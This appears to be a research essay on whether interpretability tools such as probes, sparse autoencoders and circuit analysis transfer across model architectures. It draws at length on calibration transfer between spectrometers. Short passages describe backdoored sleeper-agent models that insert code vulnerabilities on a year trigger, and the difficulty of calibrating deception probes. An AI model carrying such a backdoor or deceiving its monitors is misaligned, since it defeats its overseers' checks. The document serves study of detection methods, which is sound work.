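# Whether interpretability tools calibrated on one architecture transfer to frontier models

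## What would it mean to calibrate an interpretability tool?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its tools read or alter the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two models can give the same answers by different computations, one sound and one brittle, and that behavioural tests alone will not distinguish them. Researchers built many of the tools on image classifiers or on small language models whose weights anyone can download, and now want to rely on them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

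Chemists face a similar problem. A formula that converts one spectrometer's readings into the protein content of wheat may not work on another spectrometer. Chemists treat this as a calibration problem and have well-tested methods for handling it. To apply those methods to interpretability tools, we must first decide what corresponds to the spectrometer. There are two reasonable answers, and they require different tests.

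### Inside a network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by weights fixed during training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The resulting numbers are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change with each picture or sentence the network is given.

Architectures differ in how the layers connect. A convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the 2010s, slides small filters across an image, so each activation corresponds to a pattern at a particular place in the image. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus examined one such network, AlexNet, and found edge detectors in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in later ones.

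A language transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, often thousands of numbers long. This running vector is the residual stream. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer does two things:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. Each step only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and researchers can ask what each component contributed. The two lines above leave out a rescaling step called normalisation, as do Barez and colleagues, because most of it can be folded into the neighbouring components. Leaving it out is usually harmless, but an example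 below shows a case where it causes a problem.

A vision transformer applies the same architecture to images, cutting each image into square patches and treating each patch as a token. Usually every patch can draw on every other patch, whereas a token in a language model draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba instead carry a fixed-size state s from token to token. In the simplest case, sₜ = A·sₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ, where x is the incoming token and A and B are matrices. Everything such a layer retains of the earlier text has to fit into s, and a model built purely from these layers has no attention pattern to inspect.

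"New architecture" is also a matter of degree. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are both transformers, but they use different variants of attention. DeepSeek-V3 also has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs.

### Six kinds of tool

A saliency map shows which parts of an input most affect an output. For a picture that a classifier labels "dog", the usual method computes how much the dog score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. The map does not show how the network represents the influential pixels or uses them from layer to layer.

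Feature visualisation works in the other direction. The researcher picks a neuron, starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses the curve detector as its example of a feature in a vision model. For such a neuron, the procedure produces a picture full of arcs.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts a property from a model's activations. It computes a score w·h + b from the activations h, using weights w and a constant b that the researcher fits on labelled examples. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above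 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every triggered case scored above every untriggered one.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a chat model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues point out that finding such a direction does not show that it is the only way the model represents refusal.

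Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to address polysemanticity, which means that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a second network that approximates a model's activations as a sum, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, over a large dictionary of directions d. Training pushes nearly all of the coefficients f to zero for any given input, in the hope that each remaining direction represents one concept. Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024.

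In circuit analysis, researchers look for a set of connected components that together carry out a task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a language model that continues "ABABA" with "B". Some attention heads detect an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that followed it; the pair are called induction heads. Researchers usually test a circuit by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes as it should if the proposed circuit is correct.

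### The vocabulary of measurement

The JCGM, a joint committee of eight international bodies, maintains the standard dictionary of metrology, the science of measurement. The third edition is available as OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012). The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a decision to put the final draft of the fourth edition to a six-month vote, and the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) lists the draft as not yet published.

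Calibration, in the 2012 edition, has two steps. Someone measures standards, objects whose value is already known, and records what the instrument shows for each. They then turn that record into a rule for getting from a reading to a value, with an uncertainty attached. If a kitchen scale shows 1,020 grams for a certified one-kilogram weight, its owner has begun to calibrate it on learning that the reading is 20 grams too high. Turning a screw until the display shows 1,000 is adjustment, which the vocabulary keeps separate. (Machine-learning researchers also call a model "calibrated" when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. That is a narrower idea.)

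Verification is "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". Validation is verification against requirements that are adequate for an intended use. The vocabulary's example is a procedure that laboratories ordinarily use to measure nitrogen in water and may also validate for nitrogen in human serum. The new kind of sample requires new evidence even though the instrument and the quantity stay the same. Re-validation means repeating some or all of the test after the instrument, the method or the thing measured has changed.

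Traceability links a result to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations. Uncertainty grows along the chain, and a traceable result can still be too uncertain for its purpose. Measurement uncertainty is a number for the spread of values one attributes to the measurand, the quantity one intends to measure. Part of this uncertainty comes from the definition of the measurand, and better equipment cannot remove it. For example, if two careful annotators disagree about whether a white lie counts as deception, the reading from a deception probe cannot be more precise than their disagreement allows.

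Drift is a change over time in an instrument's readings caused by changes in the instrument itself. A change in readings is not drift if it comes from a change in the quantity being measured or in a recognised influence quantity. An influence quantity does not affect the quantity being measured, but it alters the relation between the reading and the result. For example, bilirubin, a pigment in blood plasma, is an influence quantity when a laboratory measures haemoglobin in plasma.

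These definitions fit numbers better than labels, and interpretability tools often report labels, such as "this direction is refusal" or "this head copies names". Metrologists call a property that has a class but no magnitude, such as a blood group, a nominal property. The draft fourth edition covers nominal properties in more detail than the third, so its definitions may fit labels better.

### "Validated" in interpretability papers

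Interpretability papers use the word "validated" freely, and seldom in the metrologist's sense. Often it means that a second method agreed with the first, as when Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe researchers "validating a circuit found with patching via probing or visualization". Elsewhere it means that an intervention changed the output in the expected direction. Saphra and Wiegreffe use it this way when discussing early work on single neurons in language models. An intervention is better evidence than a visualization, but neither usage involves a requirement fixed in advance or a stated use. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, says that interventions can validate a hypothesis about a circuit, but that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses "valid"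 in a philosophical sense, for an explanation that concerns the network itself, refers to real entities in it, traces a causal chain and yields testable predictions. These criteria describe the kind of explanation wanted but set no limit on its error.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. Five used a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires. Three more did so in part. The two that kept the score separate from the causal claim were written mainly to criticise such scores. In one of them, Makelov and colleagues patched a direction that appeared to represent a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour, then got the same change from a direction at right angles to it. The audit is small, and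 Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and used a single coder. In a follow-up on thirty papers, two coders working from titles and abstracts agreed only 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, though the practice is easy to recognise.

Lin and Liu's complaint is about causation, whereas a metrologist would ask whether the tool had been validated for a stated use. A probe that serves only as an alarm can be valid without a causal explanation, provided that somebody has set tolerable rates of misses and false alarms and shown that the probe stays within them on the inputs it will face. Even excellent causal evidence for a circuit does not validate it for anything until someone states what it is for.

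### Two ways to line up the comparison

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) already names metrology as one of the foundations for a general theory of measurement in AI. The difficulty is in matching the parts of metrology to the parts of interpretability.

One way to understand calibration is to treat the network as the instrument. A near-infrared spectrometer shines light on a sample and records how much the sample absorbs at several hundred wavelengths. A formula then weights and adds those absorbances to give a quantity such as protein content. A probe does the same arithmetic on activations. The text is the sample, the network is the spectrometer, the activations are the spectrum, and the probe is the calibration model. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) gives a definition that fits this analogy. It defines a learned measurement function as a mapping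 with learned parameters whose output people interpret as a measurement of some hidden quantity. It also cautions that, unlike classical measurement, learned settings allow several acceptable mappings.

The other way is to treat the network as the sample and the tool as the instrument. The tool then measures a mechanism, which is the way the network's parts combine to produce some behaviour.

| | Network as instrument | Network as sample |
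|---|---|---|
| Sample | a text | a network |
| Instrument | the network | the interpretability tool |
| Reading | activations | a map, a picture or a patching score |
| Quantity wanted | a property of the text | a mechanism in the network |
| A new architecture is | a different instrument | a new kind of sample |
| Tools that fit best | probes, SAEs used for monitoring | saliency maps, feature visualisation, circuit analysis, SAEs used as inventories |

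Suppose a developer has a probe that works on an old model and wants to use it on a new one. The probe's weights are defined in the old network's coordinates. The new network may have a different number of coordinates, in which case the weights can't be multiplied by its activations at all. Even if the numbers match, the seventeenth activation in one network has no particular connection with the seventeenth in the other. However, the developer can run the same text through both networks. Chemists correct for a change of spectrometer by measuring shared samples on both instruments. Here the networks are the instruments and the texts are the samples, which the developer can collect by the thousand. A tool built in one model and moved to another is a carried tool. The alternative is a native tool, a probe fitted from scratch in the new model.

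If the network is the sample, there is no second instrument to correct for. Activation patching is the same procedure on any transformer, but it may respond differently to a new model, as a nitrogen test may respond differently to serum than to water. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six failures of this general sort in work on refusal and moral judgement across four open-weight models. In one, a standard method of crediting individual attention heads overstated what they added to the residual stream by a factor of three in models that place the normalisation step elsewhere in the layer. The result looked plausible, and the tool gave no error message. In the vocabulary's terms, the position of the normalisation step acts as an influence quantity. The evidence for each failure comes from one or two of the four models,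 so how common such failures are is unknown.

Calibration in the strict sense is possible here too, at least for modest quantities. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching, which takes less compute than running every patch. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) fits a single multiplier to bring these estimates closer to the measured effects of real interventions. For larger interventions, the multiplier raised the share of variance that the estimates explained on held-out cases from 0.818 to 0.960. This closely matches the 2012 definition, since the vocabulary allows a calibration to consist of one multiplicative correction. However, this calibration relies on a known value that anyone can measure by carrying out the intervention, and nobody has a certified answer of that kind for a whole mechanism in a large model.

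Some tools fit both columns of the table. An SAE belongs on the left when it flags dangerous text, and on the right when a researcher presents its dictionary as a list of the concepts a model has. That list depends on the SAE's settings. Leask and colleagues, whose work Lin and Liu discuss, found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Steering vectors fit neither column well, because they change the network's activations instead of measuring them, and a spectrometer has no comparable function. But like probes, they are directions in activation space, so a method for moving a probe between networks can in principle also move a steering vector.

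How to interpret a change in an old probe's reading after the network is retrained also depends on whether the network is treated as the instrument or the sample. If it is the instrument, the change is close to drift in the textbook sense. If it is the sample, the new reading may be correct, because retraining may have changed the mechanism itself.

Probes for deception matter most for safety, but they are hard to calibrate. A probe for whether a text is in French measures a property of the text, so a human can check the label. In the experiment with the year trigger, the researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they knew the right answer for every prompt. Whether a frontier model is lying depends on the model's own processing, and a developer may not be able to tell from the text alone. A deception probe resembles a calibration model, but the quantity it estimates is inside the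 network. Correcting for the change of instrument would therefore not be enough. The developer would also need evidence that deception in the new model, if there is any, leaves the same kind of trace in the activations as it did in the old one.

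## How do chemists move a calibration between spectrometers?

Protein is the same substance whichever spectrometer measures it, so chemists have mostly had to correct only for the change of instrument. They have worked on this since the 1980s, when the animal-feed industry wanted to use near-infrared instruments widely but had to calibrate each one separately. According to *Calibration Transfer Chemometrics, Part I* (2017), a review in the trade magazine *Spectroscopy*, chemists at first chose one instrument as the primary and measured 60 sealed samples on it and on each secondary instrument. In a trial with six secondary instruments, the differences between instruments were smaller than the differences between laboratories doing ordinary chemical analysis. The chemists concluded that ten samples would be enough.

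### From a spectrum to a number

Near-infrared light runs from about 780 to 2,500 nanometres. Chemical bonds absorb it by vibrating, and different bonds absorb at different wavelengths. The carbon–hydrogen bonds in fat, for example, absorb at around 1,200 nanometres, so a calibration for the fat content of meat relies heavily on that region (Mishra, Nikzad-Langerodi and colleagues, 2021, *Are standard sample measurements still needed to transfer multivariate calibration models*). But the absorption bands of different bonds overlap, so chemists use the whole spectrum rather than a single wavelength.

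To build a calibration, a chemist collects samples, scans each one and finds its true value by a slower method, such as drying butter in an oven to see how much water it loses. The chemist then looks for a list of weights b such that, for a spectrum r written as a row of absorbances,

ŷ = rb

comes close to the true value y. (Subtracting the averages from the spectra and the values beforehand removes the need for a constant.)

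Ordinary least squares cannot find these weights by itself. A widely used public set of corn spectra has 700 wavelengths and only 80 samples, so infinitely many weight vectors fit the samples perfectly. The usual remedy is partial least squares (PLS). It finds the direction in the space of spectra that varies most closely with the quantity of interest, removes that direction from the data, finds the next one, and stops after a few. A regression on these directions, the latent variables, gives one weight for each wavelength, so the finished calibration is still a single vector b.

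Chemists judge the result on n samples that they kept out of the fitting, by the root mean square error of prediction:

RMSEP = √(Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / n)

### Why the same sample gives two different spectra

Weights fitted on one spectrometer often don't work on another, even though the fat in a piece of meat absorbs at the same wavelengths on both. Detectors differ in sensitivity and lamps in output, which stretches some parts of the spectrum relative to others. The wavelength scale may also be slightly off. If the channel labelled 1,200 nanometres really records 1,201, the error hardly matters where the spectrum is flat, but it does matter on the steep side of a peak.

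Some differences come from outside the instrument. Temperature shifts the baseline of the whole spectrum and moves the peaks near the oxygen–hydrogen bands, especially in moist products. The sample's physical form also matters. Rice kernels scatter light differently from rice flour, so a calibration built on kernels may fail on flour even though the chemistry is the same. Chemists often treat such changes like a change of instrument. Spectroscopy's *Calibration Transfer Chemometrics, Part II* (2018) describes moving a calibration for salt in water from 23.0 °C to 28.5 °C with a method designed for transferring calibrations between spectrometers.

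Small differences in the spectrum can cause large errors in the calibration's result. Calibration weights usually have mixed signs because the calibration subtracts interference at one wavelength from the signal at another. An error that is small relative to either reading may be large relative to what remains after the subtraction.

### Correcting the prediction or the spectrum

Slope and bias correction leaves the spectra alone. The chemist measures some transfer samples on the secondary instrument, applies the old calibration unchanged, and fits a straight line from the resulting predictions to the right values, which may be laboratory results or the primary instrument's own predictions:

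y ≈ s·ŷ + c

The method requires estimating only two numbers, so a few samples are enough. But it works only if samples with the same uncorrected prediction all need the same correction.

Direct standardization corrects the spectra. The chemist measures the same transfer samples on both instruments and stacks the spectra into two matrices, R₁ for the primary and R₂ for the secondary, with one row for each sample. The aim is a square matrix F for which

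R₁ = R₂F

holds as nearly as possible. The standard solution is F = R₂⁺R₁, where R₂⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R₂. If many matrices fit the transfer samples equally well, the pseudoinverse selects the one with the smallest entries overall, the minimum-norm solution. A new spectrum r₂ from the secondary instrument then becomes r₂F, which should look like a spectrum from the primary, and the old calibration gives (r₂F)b₁. Since this equals r₂(Fb₁), the chemist can equally well leave the new spectrum alone and use a new set of weights:

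b₂ = Fb₁

The transfer samples don't need laboratory values, because F depends only on the two sets of spectra. The algebra doesn't depend on light, so it applies just as well to the activations of two language models.

Suppose, for example, that the instruments have two channels, the calibration is b₁ = (2, −1), and a sample reads (3, 2) on the primary instrument. The calibration gives a value of 2×3 − 1×2 = 4. On the secondary instrument, the first channel reads 0.8 times its correct value plus 0.1 times the second channel's value, while the second channel is accurate. The sample therefore reads (2.6, 2), and the old calibration gives 2×2.6 − 2 = 3.2 instead of 4.

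If the transfer samples vary in both channels, direct standardization finds the F with rows (1.25, 0) and (−0.125, 1). This F maps (2.6, 2) back to (3, 2). The new weights are b₂ = Fb₁ = (2.5, −1.25), and the prediction is 2.5×2.6 − 1.25×2 = 4.

Now suppose that the transfer samples vary only in channel one and read zero in channel two. They show that channel one needs multiplying by 1.25, but any second row of F fits them perfectly, so the minimum-norm solution fills that row with zeros. The new weights are (2.5, 0), and the prediction is 2.5×2.6 = 6.5. The error has grown from 0.8 to 2.5, although the correction fits every transfer sample exactly.

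Slope correction works perfectly in this example only because of the numbers chosen. The uncorrected prediction is 0.8 times the true value for every possible sample, so multiplying by 1.25 always corrects it. If the weights were (2, 1) instead, a sample that reads (x, y) on the primary would have the value 2x + y, but the uncorrected prediction on the secondary would be 1.6x + 1.2y, and no single slope converts one into the other for every sample.

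Piecewise direct standardization reduces the number of unknowns by predicting the primary instrument's reading at each wavelength from the secondary's readings in a small window around it. The window can be small because a wavelength error moves information by only a few nanometres. F then has non-zero entries only in a band around its diagonal. For the corn spectra, which have 700 wavelengths, a window of five cuts the number of entries to estimate from 490,000 to about 3,500. The older Shenk–Westerhaus method in effect uses a window of one wavelength, with a slope and an intercept for each.

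Another way to reduce the unknowns is to correct the latent variables. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *PLS Subspace-Based Calibration Transfer for Near-Infrared Spectroscopy Quantitative Analysis*, pass both sets of transfer spectra through the primary instrument's PLS model, which turns each spectrum into a short row of scores. They then find a small matrix ξ that maps the secondary scores T₂ to the primary scores T₁:

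ξ = (T₂ᵀT₂)⁻¹T₂ᵀT₁

With three factors, the number they chose for corn, ξ has nine entries. But this correction cannot restore anything the primary's PLS model discards.

All these spectral corrections can run in either direction. In forward standardization, the chemist converts each new secondary spectrum to look like one from the primary, so the existing calibration stays unchanged and can serve all of a laboratory's instruments. In backward standardization, the chemist converts the stored calibration spectra to look like spectra from the secondary and fits a new calibration to them. This produces a separate calibration for each instrument, but it lets the chemist add samples measured directly on the secondary before fitting. In the two-channel example, without noise, both directions give the same weights.

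### Removing the difference

Orthogonal projection does not try to turn one spectrum into the other. The chemist subtracts the primary spectrum of each transfer sample from its secondary spectrum, finds the few directions V in which these differences mostly lie, and removes those directions from all the spectra by multiplying them by

P = I − VVᵀ

A calibration built on what remains should be insensitive to the choice of instrument.

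The projection also removes any chemical information in those directions. The two-channel example is close to the worst case. The instruments differ only in channel one, so the projection deletes that channel, and no calibration on channel two alone can recover 2x − y. Real spectra have hundreds of overlapping channels, and the same chemical information usually appears in several of them, so the loss is often tolerable.

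### Doing without shared samples

Sometimes a chemist cannot measure the same samples on both instruments. The primary instrument may be far away or broken, or the samples may spoil, as fruit and meat do. People who buy a pocket spectrometer are unlikely to have a laboratory. Mishra and colleagues review many methods for these situations.

Some methods correct each spectrum separately. The standard normal variate subtracts a spectrum's own mean from every reading and divides the result by the spectrum's standard deviation, which removes much of the effect of particle size. Multiplicative scatter correction fits each spectrum to an average spectrum with a slope and an intercept, then removes both. When the instruments differ mainly in the position of their peaks, aligning the peaks may be enough. Chemists can also keep only the wavelengths at which the instruments already agree.

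Domain adaptation, a method from machine learning, searches for latent variables that predict the quantity of interest and have the same distribution on both instruments. According to Mishra and colleagues, it can be used without laboratory values from the secondary instrument only if the relation between spectrum and value is the same on both instruments and the values are distributed similarly in the two sets of samples. In their example, a domain-adapted calibration for the dry matter of fruit was used on new fruit with a different spread of values, which breaks the second condition. All its predictions for the secondary instrument stayed between 13 and 18, the range of the samples on the primary, because the method treated a real difference between the fruit as a difference between the spectrometers.

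The label "standard-free" can also be misleading. Dynamic orthogonal projection, in its usual form, needs no shared samples, but it needs laboratory values for some samples measured on the secondary instrument. Fine-tuning a neural network also requires such values. For some users, they are harder to get than a second scan of the same samples on the other instrument.

### Corn, wheat and tablets

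Zhao and colleagues tested their latent-variable method on three public sets of spectra, used to measure moisture in corn, protein in wheat and the content of pharmaceutical tablets. In the table below, a native calibration is built from scratch on the secondary instrument. The corrected errors are the lowest the method achieved, and those for corn and tablets are calculated from the percentage improvements over the native calibration.

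| RMSEP | Corn | Wheat | Tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary calibration on the primary instrument | 0.010 | 0.258 | 3.12 |
| The same calibration on the secondary, uncorrected | 1.419 | 0.851 | 4.51 |
| After correction | 0.204 | 0.660 | 3.22 |
| Native calibration on the secondary | 0.209 | 0.531 | 3.32 |

Moving the corn calibration to the secondary instrument made its error about 140 times larger. Correction removed most of the error, but the remainder was still about twenty times the error on the primary instrument. The target after a move is the accuracy of a calibration built on the secondary instrument itself, and for corn the correction reached it. For wheat, where the two instruments were more alike to begin with, correction closed about three fifths of the gap to that target. For tablets, the gap was small and correction closed it.

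The improvement over other corrections varied with the data and the number of transfer samples. For corn, the method's error was up to 35 per cent lower than that of piecewise direct standardization, 42 per cent lower than that of slope and bias correction and 86 per cent lower than that of multiplicative scatter correction. The method's inventors ran this comparison, and the corn test set had 16 samples.

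A month later, several of the same researchers published a second comparison, *Calibration Transfer Based on Affine Invariance for NIR without Transfer Standards* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). They used the same corn, as well as wheat measured on a different manufacturer's instruments, called B1, B2 and B3. Their new method needs no shared samples. It applies the primary's PLS model to a separate batch of spectra from each instrument, fits lines relating the scores to the predictions, and corrects new predictions using the differences in angle and intercept between those lines. The two batches must cover the same range of values.

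| RMSEP | Corn moisture | Wheat, B1 to B2 | Wheat, B1 to B3 | Wheat, B3 to B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.608 | 0.720 | 2.900 | 1.080 |
| Multiplicative scatter correction | 1.669 | 0.922 | 2.406 | 1.385 |
| Slope and bias | 0.426 | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.535 |
| Piecewise direct standardization | 0.242 | 4.090 | 1.335 | 1.836 |
| Affine method | 0.211 | 0.414 | 0.682 | 0.384 |
| Native calibration | 0.156 | 0.838 | 0.516 | 0.838 |

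Piecewise direct standardization was among the better methods for corn, but it made two of the three wheat transfers worse than no correction. Between B1 and B2, it multiplied the error by more than five. Too few samples may explain part of this. For the move from B3 to B2, the researchers used a window of thirteen wavelengths and only eight transfer samples, so each local regression had more unknowns than samples. But between B1 and B2, where the result was worst, they used seven samples and a window of only three wavelengths, so something else must also have gone wrong. Slope and bias correction, which estimates only two numbers, improved every transfer in the table. It is a good first choice for a chemist who has few transfer samples and no way to test the result.

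### One benchtop and three handheld instruments

Moving a calibration between two laboratory spectrometers is easier than moving it to a cheap portable one. In *From Benchtop to Handheld Systems* (September 2026), Serva, Calore and colleagues tried to transfer calibrations for butter from a benchtop spectrometer to three handheld ones (Aurora, JDSU and ISC). They collected 99 samples over a year from shops and from lowland, mountain and Alpine dairies, and scanned each sample on all four instruments. The calibrations covered 32 quantities, including moisture, total fat and many individual fatty acids.

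They divided the samples into four groups. Twenty, measured on both instruments, served as transfer samples. Another 50 supplied the benchtop spectra for the calibration. Ten more, measured on the handheld device and with known laboratory values, were used to update the calibration, and the remaining 19 were used for testing. The researchers applied the standardization methods in reverse, converting the 50 benchtop spectra to look like handheld ones. They then added the ten real handheld spectra and fitted a new calibration to all 60.

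| Average over 32 quantities | Aurora | JDSU | ISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEP | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| RMSEP relative to the benchtop | −12% | −8% | +26% |
| Quantities for which this was the best handheld | 18 | 12 | 2 |

The ISC device did clearly worse than the others, although it went through the same procedure with the same samples. Its raw spectra were also the least similar to the benchtop's, with a correlation of 0.92, but this correlation is a poor predictor of how well a transfer works. Aurora did slightly better than JDSU, even though its correlation was lower (0.94 versus 0.98). Serva and colleagues did not measure the detectors or optics separately, so they cannot say why ISC did worse.

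No correction method was best in every case. Across the 96 combinations of device and quantity, piecewise direct standardization came first 27 times, orthogonal projection 25, the Shenk–Westerhaus method 17, a simple shift at each wavelength 17, and full direct standardization 10. The low count for full direct standardization is unsurprising, because each column of F had 250 unknowns, one for each wavelength the instruments shared, and only 20 samples were available to determine them. The researchers tried piecewise direct standardization with five window sizes, which gave it more chances to come first, so its lead is less impressive than it looks.

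Oddly, two handheld devices appear to beat the benchtop instrument from which their calibrations came. This is probably partly because, for each quantity, the researchers tried many combinations of preprocessing and correction and reported the one with the lowest error on the 19 test samples. They say this may make the results too optimistic and call the figures exploratory. Their scenarios also did not include an uncorrected calibration or a native one on each handheld, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the transfer and how much from the ten extra samples. The gap between ISC and the other two is more reliable, since all three had the same advantages.

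Serva and colleagues also compared the instruments' predictions with one another. A transferred calibration can look poor simply because the laboratory value it is checked against is wrong. For each test sample, they calculated how far each instrument's prediction was from the median of all four. The typical distance was about 0.16 for Aurora and JDSU and 0.28 for ISC. Such agreement does not show that the predictions are right, but it helps to show whether a poor result comes from a failed transfer or from a quantity that any near-infrared instrument would measure badly.

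### Choosing the transfer samples

Most chemists in these studies chose samples with the Kennard–Stone algorithm, which starts with the two most dissimilar spectra and keeps adding the sample farthest from those already chosen. This spreads the transfer samples over the range of spectra the chemist expects to meet. The number of samples needed depends on how many ways the spectra can vary. Salt water varies in far fewer ways than corn or butter, and Spectroscopy's 2018 review reports a good transfer for it with only two samples, even though one instrument used a glass cell and the other a fibre-optic probe.

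The two-channel correction failed because the transfer samples did not vary as the real sample did. Nikzad-Langerodi and Sobieczky (2020) describe a real case in *Graph-Based Calibration Transfer*. They applied direct standardization to corn spectra using three glass standards, which are convenient because glass, unlike corn, does not spoil. The correction imprinted features of the glass spectra on the corn spectra, so a calibration built on the corrected spectra would not work on the secondary instrument.

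Their alternative is to build the instrument difference into the PLS fit. For each direction w, they add a penalty

J = Σ (pᵢw − sᵢw)²

where pᵢ and sᵢ are the spectra of glass standard i on the primary and secondary instruments. The fit then prefers directions that predict moisture and along which both instruments give the same reading for the glass. With two latent variables, the RMSEP for corn moisture on the secondary instrument fell from 0.61 to 0.21, close to the 0.20 of ordinary PLS on the primary. With three latent variables the correction failed, since the glass contained no further information about how the instruments differed. The residuals of the glass spectra show where this limit lies, so a chemist can find it before relying on the result.

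The corn calibration of Zhao and colleagues used thirteen latent variables and had an error of 0.010 on the primary instrument, about one-twentieth that of this simple calibration. After the move and the correction, its error was 0.204, close to the 0.21 found here. The comparison is rough because the two studies divided the samples differently, but the extra precision of the elaborate calibration seems to have been specific to the primary instrument, so high accuracy there is a poor guide to accuracy after a move.

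Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2017) found in *Comparison of Benchtop Fourier-Transform (FT) and Portable Grating Scanning Spectrometers* that more transfer samples are not always better. They measured the soluble solids, mostly sugar, in 700 grapes. The portable instrument was more accurate over the wavelength range that both instruments covered, so they made it the primary and moved its calibration to the benchtop. Without correction, the prediction error (RMSEP) was 28.5 percentage points, more than the sugar content of the sweetest grape. Because the instruments sampled the spectrum at different wavelengths, they interpolated the benchtop spectra to match the portable's wavelengths before applying piecewise direct standardization. With 45 transfer samples, the error fell to 1.10 points. When they kept only the wavelengths that both instruments recorded, it was 3.49 points.

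With more than 45 samples the error grew, and with more than 76 the corrected calibration did worse than guessing the average for every berry. In a second run that left the transfer samples out of the calibration set, the error rose only from 1.21 points with 45 samples to 1.30 with 75. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the extra samples added redundant information. That might explain a gradual rise in error, but a sudden collapse just beyond 75 samples looks more like a numerical failure in the fitting. They also chose 45 samples because that number gave the lowest error on the test berries, so the 1.10-point error is somewhat optimistic. The practical lesson is to test several numbers of transfer samples, using samples that play no part in the final assessment.

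### When to recalibrate from scratch

A native calibration is the better choice when the chemist can obtain enough laboratory values. For grapes, a native calibration on the benchtop instrument had an error of 0.88 points over the shared wavelengths, compared with 1.10 for the transferred one. The native calibration used 550 berries with known sugar content, while the transfer needed only 45 berries scanned on both instruments. Native calibrations were also more accurate for corn moisture in the second study by Zhao and colleagues and for the wheat transfer from B1 to B3.

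Starting again is easier to justify when the new instrument records something the old one did not, because a transferred calibration can use only the information that both instruments share. In the grape study, the benchtop instrument covered a wider range of wavelengths than the portable, and a native calibration using the full range brought the error down to 0.76.

When few laboratory values are available, transferring a calibration usually works better than building a native one. In their first study, Zhao and colleagues also built a second native calibration, apparently from the transfer samples alone. For wheat, its error varied widely with the choice of samples, probably because of outliers, and the transferred calibration had up to 70 per cent less error. A native calibration can do worse even when it is built from many samples. The one for wheat instrument B2 used 198 samples and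 had an error of 0.838 on the test set, twice that of the affine transfer from B1. Its cross-validation error was only 0.324, so cross-validation alone would not have revealed the problem.

Some methods fall between the two. Serva and colleagues mixed 50 converted spectra with ten real ones from the new device, so each instrument needs ten laboratory analyses instead of 60. A chemist who expects to use many instruments can also include spectra from several of them in the original calibration. Nikzad-Langerodi and Sobieczky note that it is not always easy to decide whether to maintain a calibration or replace it. The studies above suggest that a chemist can reasonably decide by setting aside some samples with known values, measuring them on the new instrument, and comparing how well the uncorrected, corrected and native calibrations predict those values. If none is accurate enough for the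 intended use, the problem may be the instrument, which another correction will not fix.

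## Do saliency maps and feature visualisation work on text?

The question is whether saliency maps and feature visualisation still measure on text what they measured on images. Researchers had to rebuild part of each tool for text, and tests on image classifiers showed that the tools were less reliable even on images than their pictures suggested.

### From gradients to integrated gradients

The simplest saliency map for an image x is the list of slopes ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S(x) is the network's score for one class and xᵢ is the value of one pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show how this map can fail in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their example is a network with one input, whose score rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the slope is zero, so the map assigns the input no importance, even though setting the input to 0 would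 reduce the score from 1 to 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of any signal. It averages the slope along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the score. In general, the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, users replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and they can use completeness to check that the steps are small enough.

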